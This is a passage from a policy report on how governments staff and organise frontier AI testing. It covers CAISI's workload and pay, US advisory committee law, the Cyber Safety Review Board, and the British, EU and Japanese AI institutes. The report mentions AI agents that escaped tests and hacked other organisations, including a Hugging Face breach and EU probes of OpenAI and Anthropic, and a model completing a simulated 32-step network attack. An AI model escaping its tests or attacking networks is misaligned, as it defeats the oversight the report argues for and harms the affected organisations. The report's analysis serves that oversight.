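| The same, if each review takes 60 days | 4 | 48 | 96 |
| 24 new models and 72 updates, all with full reviews | 8 | 96 | 192 |
| 24 full reviews and 72 short ones (four testers for a week) | 2 full, 1 or 2 short | About 30 | About 60 |

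The workload would be heavier than average in some months. If launches happened at random times through the year, four or more reviews would overlap on about one day in seven. Real launches are likely to cluster more than that, because companies hurry to respond to a rival's launch.

A centre with 80 staff, the bottom of the FAS range, would have at most 60 people in evaluation, research and security combined. It could handle an ordinary month but not a busy one. With 150 staff, it would have at least 97 people in those jobs, just enough for four reviews at once if almost all of them worked only on reviews.

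Updates make the biggest difference to how many testers the centre needs. If every developer updates each model three times a year and every update gets a full review, the centre needs more testers than FAS has proposed. If most updates get a quick check, it needs about 60. Staffing therefore depends heavily on which changes are big enough to require a new review. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, and lets the under secretary work out the details.

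Computing power is a smaller constraint, since testers only have to run a model, not train it. More staff wouldn't fix the gaps in the science, however, so a centre could finish every review on time and still miss a danger. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed ways to measure a loss of control over a model or recursive self-improvement. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because it is less clear why they act as they do (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

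### Models in use before release

A review tied to the release date also starts late. Suppose Marlow's employees begin to use Marlow 5 on 1 November, four months before its release on 1 March. A 30-day review would start on 30 January, after the model had spent three months writing Marlow's code and running agents on its network. The model behind the Hugging Face breach was also unreleased.

Under the SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim and colleagues, embedded government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. FRONTIER's July text is less strict. An IVO's assessment must cover internal use, but six months can pass between reports, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If new information shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, the auditor has seven days to report it, but this helps only if the auditor is monitoring closely enough to notice.

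Developers produce too many unfinished versions of a model for anyone to review them all, so the law would have to name the events that trigger a test. Sensible triggers would be a model's first use by employees outside the training team, its first connection to the internet, and its first work on its successor. In the illustration, a second full review for each of the 24 models would bring the total to 48 a year and the average to four at once, the same load as a busy month. The second review could be shorter if the model hadn't changed much.

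Testing models before internal use would also slow the developer's own research, while a review at the end mostly wouldn't. Some lawmakers want the government to be able to slow that research. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Enforcing those limits would require measurements that the Institute for Security and Technology says don't exist yet.

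Most of the SAFE draft's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, which Hashim calls a very long wait given the speed of AI. He is right about the risk, but FAS expects its own centre to take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. With an earlier deadline, evaluators might start before they had a secure place to work.

### Can the government hire these people?

The obvious objection to government testing is that agencies can't match industry pay. The pay scale for most federal professionals stops just under $200,000 a year. Frontier developers can offer an experienced researcher several times that, much of it in shares.

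FAS suggests faster hiring, retention bonuses and the government's special pay scales for senior scientists, which go up to roughly $225,000. The June draft would go further by letting CAISI pay critical experts above the normal scale. The Institute for Security and Technology is sceptical of OpenAI's proposal to copy the hiring powers Congress gave the CHIPS programme, which subsidises chip factories. The institute says those powers speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap.

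The government could afford to close the pay gap, though. Paying 100 testers $400,000 each, instead of the $200,000 they might otherwise earn, would add $20 million a year before benefits. The objection is political, because $400,000 is the president's salary. But Congress already lets bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than most agencies.

Government can attract testers with more than pay. CAISI has built a small, well-regarded team on government salaries, and its testers see unreleased models from several competing companies, which no developer can offer. Researchers could also come for a year or two and then go back, as OpenAI has proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, because hardly anyone outside the developers has the right experience. It wants rules that stop testers from working on their former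 employers' models and make them wait before they return to industry.

Those rules would also help with a problem that higher pay can't solve, which is that experts at any developer have reason to wonder whether they could be removed from a government job for having worked there. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. A published conflict-of-interest rule would tell candidates in advance which jobs they could take.

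Private auditors have an advantage over a government laboratory because they can pay testers more. But they would recruit from the same small group of people, and the under secretary would still need experts to judge whether the auditors were competent. If five auditors each hired 12 testers but the government hired nobody who could check their work, no official could properly assess the 60 testers' reports.

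## Where does the expert advice come from, and how independent is it?

Officials who can't judge a test result themselves can ask people outside government. Federal agencies often do this through advisory committees, which meet a few times a year, study a question and make recommendations. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Congress passed the act in 1972, when committees had multiplied with little public scrutiny and senators worried that private interests could use them to influence officials out of public view.

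### What the act requires

The act covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It would cover, for example, a group of twelve outsiders set up by the Commerce Secretary to advise on how to test models such as the fictional Marlow 5.

Before the panel meets, the department must file a charter with Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees. The charter states the panel's objectives, duties, likely cost, number of meetings and expected end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch*. Because this panel is the secretary's own idea, the department must also explain to the GSA why it needs the panel and why an existing committee or a public hearing couldn't do the job.

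The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. A committee of twelve AI company executives would probably fail that test, but the act doesn't specify how many academics or critics would be enough to balance it.

The department announces the panel's meetings in the Federal Register and normally lets the public attend. It can close a meeting that covers classified information or trade secrets, as meetings about unreleased models often would. A federal official makes the decision and does not have to follow the panel's recommendation.

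The panel ends automatically after two years unless the secretary renews it or a statute provides otherwise, as GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Charters* explains. The secretary can also dissolve it sooner. Only Congress can abolish a committee that a statute requires. Of the advisory committees in 2023, statutes required 58%, presidents had ordered 3%, and agencies had chosen to create the rest, some with specific permission from Congress.

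Advisory committees without a statutory mandate are easier to cut. An executive order in 1993 aimed to reduce their number, and by 2011 there were 469, 41% fewer than in 1993, according to the government guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, from ACUS.

An administration that doesn't want advice can stop a committee from meeting even if Congress requires the committee to exist. Under the act, the committee can't meet unless a federal official calls or approves the meeting. A president may also remove the members. PYMNTS (2026) reported that Trump fired every member of the National Science Board in 2026. The board oversees the National Science Foundation, has existed by law since 1950, and has more power than an advisory committee.

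### Groups that escape the act

An agency that finds these rules inconvenient has several ways around them. The act does not cover:

- Committees made up entirely of federal employees. In 2005 an appeals court ruled, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders who attend meetings don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto.
- Groups whose participants give their individual opinions or exchange facts.
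- Subcommittees that report to a parent committee and not directly to an official.
- Committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The U.S. Code also exempts those of the Director of National Intelligence's office if the director finds that national security requires it.
- Committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, under another section of the U.S. Code. The academy is a private body with its own rules on naming members and avoiding conflicts.
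- Some panels that contractors assemble. A court reached this result in 1999 for a panel that a consultant had convened for the Environmental Protection Agency, although the agency had to approve the members.

Congress can exempt a committee too, and it gave the Homeland Security Secretary a general power to exempt that department's committees.

The Super Intelligence Force could probably use more than one of these exceptions. Its members are officials, led by the Director of National Intelligence. It also has two outside participants, but under the 2005 ruling they would bring it within the act only if they could vote or block a decision. The Force has promised to consult developers, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. If it meets them one at a time, it doesn't have to open those meetings to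 the public or balance the views it hears.

### The AI committees

The table lists the main bodies that have advised the federal government on AI since 2022, along with a cybersecurity board that is the closest precedent for investigating AI incidents.

| Body | Legal basis | Members | Main output | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | A statute requires it | 27 at first, from companies, universities and civil society | Recommendations on AI policy | No public meeting between Trump's return to office and February 2026 |
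| AI Safety Institute's consortium | Research agreements with NIST | About 280 organisations by 2026 | Help with guidelines | Continues under a new name |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland Security Secretary, on Biden's order | 22, including 13 company executives | Guidance on AI in critical infrastructure | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security Secretary, on Biden's order | Up to 20 officials and private experts | Three reports on security failures | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
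| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Trump's order | Up to 24 | A report on AI risks, now in preparation | Active |

The National AI Advisory Committee first met in May 2022. Its members included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Its most relevant advice, *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), came in October, a month before the AI Safety Institute opened. The paper proposed a rapid response team for AI, which the Commerce Department would lead and departments such as Defense or Energy would co-sponsor.

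The team would have tested models, catalogued incidents and vulnerabilities, and recommended fixes. It would have handled public, restricted and classified work together. The committee wanted to put the team in an existing federally funded research centre. It cited the Defense Department's research agency, which set up a computer emergency team inside such a centre in the 1980s and had a basic service running within months.

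The Biden administration did put its institute in Commerce, but inside NIST and without an emergency team. The committee may have had little effect on that choice, because Biden's order was nearly ready when the proposal appeared. In February 2026 senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that the bill's sponsors credited the committee's recommendations, although the committee had not met in public since Trump took office.

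Members of NIST's consortium sign research agreements and contribute staff time and expertise to shared projects. Because the consortium was not set up as an advisory committee, NIST doesn't have to open its meetings or publish minutes.

Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was the most prominent of these groups. When Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced it in April 2024, the members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested what cloud companies, developers, infrastructure operators and others should each do to keep AI safe in places such as power stations.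 Two months later the new administration dismissed the board's members.

Trump's main source of outside scientific advice is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He established it in January 2025 and appointed its first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2026). They included Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who have both since signed the White House Accord.

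In October the Super Intelligence Force asked the council for a report on three areas of risk, which Gold lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". New rules in any of these areas could cost Huang's and Zuckerberg's companies money. According to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), the council's purpose is to advise on strengthening American leadership in science and technology, which is not quite the same as identifying risks.

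The council isn't very independent of the government either. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials reportedly due to supervise senior CAISI staff, co-chairs it. When reporters asked about CAISI in November, the White House mentioned the council's report, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). But a part-time council can't replace a team that tests models, because it can only assess risks from evidence that others have collected.

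### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, after Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, Biden ordered Homeland Security to set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new Cyber Safety Review Board opened in February 2022. Robert Silvers, a Homeland Security official, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The other members were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA, and security experts from the private sector.

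The board resembled the NTSB only in limited ways. Its members all had other jobs, and CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, provided the staff. The board couldn't compel anyone to give it documents. The secretary had also exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it could work in private.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft shows what the board could do despite its limits. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including that of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs than most customers.

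The board questioned Microsoft, its customers and rival cloud companies. In a report that Homeland Security published in April 2024, it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023 but later found that it had no direct evidence for it. Microsoft corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

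Nobody could fine Microsoft based on the report, but the company responded. It linked part of senior executives' pay to security goals, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. The criticism was public and specific, and it came from people whose competence other security experts recognised.

Critics still had reason to question the board's independence. Google competes with Microsoft for government email contracts, so Adkins had a conflict of interest. She stepped aside from the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert and entrepreneur, took her place as deputy chair. That dealt with the most obvious conflict, but members with company jobs might also be reluctant to criticise their employer's customers, or practices that their employer also follows. At a Senate hearing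 in January 2024, witnesses raised the members' conflicts of interest and the lack of full-time staff.

The choice of cases was another weakness. Biden had told the board to start with SolarWinds, but it began with Log4j, a flaw in widely used free software, and never published a SolarWinds review. Some of the agencies on the board had themselves failed to notice the SolarWinds hackers, so they too had a conflict of interest, which leaving companies off a board doesn't remove.

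The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks, when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day the acting Homeland Security Secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, citing the misuse of resources. The inquiry stopped without a report.

A new administration has a fair claim to choose its own advisers, and this board needed reform, but Huffman could have replaced the members or let them finish the inquiry first. At the NTSB, career investigators continue a case when the board's membership changes. The cyber board had no such staff, so its work ended when the members left.

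Two bills would create a successor whose remit includes AI. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with statutory rules on conflicts of interest and access to information (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

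The ROOT CAUSE board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, and could open an investigation only after a majority vote (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Publishing the criteria would make it harder for the board to avoid an embarrassing case without explaining why. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings couldn't make anyone liable, which might encourage companies to speak openly. But it would belong to CISA, an agency whose own mistakes it might need to examine.

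### Reactor safety and gene splicing

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has a stronger legal position than any of the AI bodies because of an argument over the planned Fermi reactor near Detroit. In June 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter that it didn't have enough evidence to say the reactor would be safe there. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the letter from the public.

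Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The commission had to send it every application to build or operate a power reactor and make the committee's report public, except for any classified passages. The commission could still overrule the committee. The Fermi reactor was built, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has its own staff and up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. His order couldn't remove the duties Congress had given the committee.

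The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, took a less formal approach to genetic engineering. It created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, at a time when scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The committee helped write safety guidelines, which NIH issued in 1976. NIH could enforce them without a new law because universities that ignored them could lose their grants. Compliance was voluntary for companies that took no NIH money.

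NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began with scientists and later added members of the public. From the 1980s it also reviewed proposals for gene therapy trials, in open meetings where anyone could hear the experts disagree. In 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve these trials because the Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing them.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had not promptly reported 652 of 691 serious adverse events to it, although its guidelines required them to. NIH's advisory committee could hold a public hearing on what had gone wrong, but for years it had advised on these trials without much of the evidence it needed.

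In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, broadened its subject and ended its reviews of individual trials, on the grounds that the field had matured. An advantage of agency control is that officials can change a committee's job when the original risk becomes familiar, but they can do so just as easily when its advice becomes inconvenient.

### Giving an AI committee some weight

Congress could give an AI committee the same right to be heard as the reactor committee. For example, a law could require CAISI to send its evaluation of Marlow 5 to an outside panel and bar officials from deciding on the release until the panel reported or 14 days passed. The panel couldn't veto the release, but officials would have to read an independent opinion first. The deadline would keep a slow panel from holding up the model.

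Publication makes the advice harder to ignore. A panel on frontier models would need to keep some findings secret, such as a method for making a weapon, but it could publish its conclusion, any dissent and the official's reply. The reactor committee's advice has been published with an exception for classified material since 1957.

Panel members who meet six times a year also need staff who can read test logs and notice when something is missing. Staff on loan from CAISI would be checking their colleagues' work. Four or five permanent employees would help, especially if the panel chose them and could ask CAISI to repeat a test.

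The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets no rules on members' financial ties, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a chapter in a legal handbook. Other laws do, but which rules apply depends on how the agency classifies each member. An expert whom the agency appoints for personal judgement usually becomes a "special government employee", who commits a crime by taking part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. These rules don't apply to a "representative", because that person speaks for an industry or another group and is expected to be biased.

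The chief executive of Marlow, an AI company, could sit on a panel as a representative of the AI industry while owning a billion dollars of Marlow shares. Special government employees on advisory committees usually disclose their finances confidentially, so the public can't easily check them for conflicts either. Congress could require both representatives and special government employees to publish their interests in AI companies and to step aside from any matter that affects their employer or its direct competitors.

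### Should company executives have seats?

Executives have information that's hard to get elsewhere, such as what their companies' models can do before outsiders have seen them and how long a proposed test would take. They can also commit their companies, so Microsoft is more likely to follow a guideline if its chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped write it. The companies don't all have the same interests. The Homeland Security board included the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which buy AI and could suffer if it failed.

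But an executive also has a duty to the company's shareholders, and a rule that delays a release can cost them a great deal. Executives who disagree on most other matters may agree that standards should stay voluntary. Large developers could also favour requirements that they already meet but smaller rivals can't afford. If a board investigates a company, its competitors may learn the company's secrets, and their criticism will look self-interested even when it's correct.

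The government also doesn't need to give developers a committee seat to get their information, because officials already talk to them often. Their December meeting on the White House Accord also covered the security of encryption, CNA reported. Consumer groups and university researchers have far less access, so a committee adds more if it includes people officials wouldn't otherwise hear from.

The NTSB has a good way of using company expertise. After a crash, it invites the airline and the manufacturer to send engineers, who help collect and interpret the evidence. They can comment on the facts and suggest findings, but they don't take part in the board's analysis or vote on the probable cause. An AI board could do the same. If an agent built on Marlow 5 broke into a hospital's computer network, Marlow's engineers would explain the logs, and people with no stake in Marlow or its rivals would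 decide what had gone wrong.

On a committee that writes general guidance, by contrast, a minority of company seats seems reasonable if the members disclose their interests. Filling the other seats is harder, because many experts on frontier AI have financial ties to a developer, whereas nuclear regulators can recruit retired engineers and national laboratory scientists. It would help to pay members properly for their time and to let them sell their shares without a large tax bill. Federal law already offers that tax relief to many full-time officials, but not to special government employees.

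## How have other governments organised the same work?

Britain, the European Union and Japan also put this work in the executive branch, but in different kinds of office. Britain built a large technical unit in a ministry and gave it no power over companies. The EU uses an office of the European Commission, its executive, and that office can demand information and test models without a developer's consent. Japan set up a small secretariat in a public agency.

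The staff figures in the table, except the EU's, come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). That report lists about 60 staff for the EU office, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it, put the number at over 140 in June 2026, according to Agence Europe.

| Body | Host | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | About 200 | None |
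| EU AI Office | European Commission | Over 140, with over 40 in its safety unit | Information, access to models, restrictions, fines |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30, some part-time | None |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | About 60 | None |

### Britain's technical unit

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September Hogarth wrote that the department had employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

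The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No act of Parliament created it, so a minister could close it about as easily as a Commerce Secretary could close CAISI.

Its first outside advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute. Anne Keast-Butler, head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, also sat on the advisory board, so the intelligence services were represented from the start.

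The institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. More than half of the top salary is an allowance for technical talent, added to an ordinary civil service salary. £145,000 is about $190,000, slightly less than the top of the normal American federal scale, but recruiting at that level is easier in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco. The institute also hires openly from AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. In the US, Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because of a similar background.

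The institute's recruitment pages have given its budget as £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. That is roughly $440,000 for each of its about 200 staff, compared with $250,000 at CAISI, even counting CAISI's temporary loan. The difference matters because thoroughly testing a current model takes a lot of computing.

In March 2026 the institute published tests of seven models on a simulated company network. The complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens (fragments of words that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending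 the network, so the tests don't show that a model could take over a well-defended one.

The institute warned in July that cheaper tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An official who compared a cheap test of the invented model Marlow 5 with an expensive test of its predecessor could wrongly conclude that Marlow 5 was less dangerous.

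Developers don't have to give the institute access. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to government testing, but five months later Politico reported that most still hadn't let the institute test their models before release. By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. CAISI counts evaluations rather than models, so its total of more than 40 can't be compared directly with the institute's.

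### A new government and a new name

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the institute in his department with the same leaders. But in August the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and Kyle also wanted to establish the institute in law and make it more independent of ministers. He left the department in September 2025 without introducing a bill to do either.

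Kyle changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes this as a sharper focus on national security. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse material. Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

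Much of the older work continued. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the research agenda that followed in May covered human control of AI systems and AI's potential to disrupt society or manipulate opinion. By contrast, when CAISI was renamed a month later, it also got the job of comparing American models with foreign rivals.

The institute's links with intelligence grew closer in September 2025, when Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and Transformer reports that the institute's findings inform regulators' work.

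GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA. But in Britain a civilian department employs the testers and publishes many of their results, so a developer can talk to people with access to secrets without handing its model to a spy agency.

### The EU's enforcing office

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, not an independent regulator, and it promotes the industry as well as policing it. The Commission lists a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" beside the units for compliance and safety.

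The act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, normally counts as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

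Marlow 5 would easily pass that threshold. Marlow would have to notify the Commission, but it could release the model in Europe on 1 March without permission. If officials had doubts about it, they could take these steps:

1. The Office requests documents and other information.
2. If the answers aren't enough, or if outside experts have warned of a systemic risk, the Office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. Marlow must give them access.
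3. The Commission can require Marlow to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
4. The Commission can fine Marlow up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Marlow earned $5 billion a year, the maximum would be $150 million.

The detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the case against it and respond. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

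### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but at least some of the requests must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

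One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor a model after release. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

The Office faced a harder case when AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The legal duty to report therefore does little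 to reveal incidents that developers haven't noticed.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

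Any case will have to settle whether the act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

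The act's text could support either side. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that arise from "development". The Commission would have a stronger case if the unreleased model was a version of one that the company already sold in Europe. Otherwise it might have to make the strained argument that an escape puts a model on the market.

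Staffing is another weakness of the EU AI Office. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the size of the current safety unit, although other units also contribute. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Office, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos.

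### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members, most of them academics, serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, with at most three from any country. Their declarations of interest are public. Company representatives sit on a separate advisory forum.

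If the panel warns the Office about a systemic risk, the Office can use the warning as legal grounds for evaluating a model. American advisory committees on AI have no comparable right. The panel already seems to have influenced the Office somewhat. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, and Punto Informatico reports that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on the panel's advice.

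Completely independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI. Another, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As a panel member, he could end up judging an evaluation he had helped to plan.

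### Japan's small secretariat

Japan announced its AI Safety Institute in early 2024 and put its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security. The agency comes under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including those for defence, health and foreign affairs. Five public research and technology bodies contribute expertise.

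A steering committee and a conference of ministries discuss policy. The secretariat does the technical work through six teams, for planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical uses. Its main products are guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system or attack it to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released free software and test data based on these guides, because many companies lacked the expertise to turn the guides into tests. About ten companies then joined a group to suggest improvements.

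This is closer to NIST's traditional work than to testing unreleased frontier models. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but its March 2026 report still lists an in-house system for evaluating frontier models as something to build.

The same report describes the Japan AI Safety Institute's problems. Civil service pay makes hiring harder. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization", and its partners have different computer systems and rules for handling information. Its layers of governance also make it hard to act quickly. If Marlow 5 broke into a Japanese hospital's computers, staff from the security agency, health ministry and police might first have to work out which files they could share.

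The government decided in December 2025 to roughly double the institute's staff immediately and have it evaluate models. Three months later, the report still put the staff at about 30. More staff should help with testing, but they won't by themselves reduce the number of ministries that have to agree.

### The network of institutes

The three bodies and CAISI belong to an international network that began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Its other members are Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network has no power over its members or over companies. The members meet every few months, compare methods and sometimes run the same test together.

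After the 2024 pilot test on Llama, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well two downloadable models followed safety rules in ten languages, using more than 6,000 prompts. The quality of safeguards varied between languages, as did the reliability of another AI model used as a judge, so the testers still needed people who spoke each language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the participants.

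A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name fits the Trump administration's language, but the network already did mostly measurement. NIST later published the network's agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part.

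By July 2026 the network had a longer best-practice guide to automated tests of language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Shared methods would let one government reuse another's results and spare developers some duplicate tests. But the governments would have to trust each other with details of an unreleased model, and network membership doesn't guarantee that trust.

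### What the United States could copy

The United States could fairly easily copy Britain's advantage in hiring. Pay can't explain why CAISI has less than a third of the British institute's staff. CAISI would need a larger budget and clear rules on hiring from AI developers. The president could also make its director a White House adviser without asking Congress, as the British prime minister made Leung an adviser.

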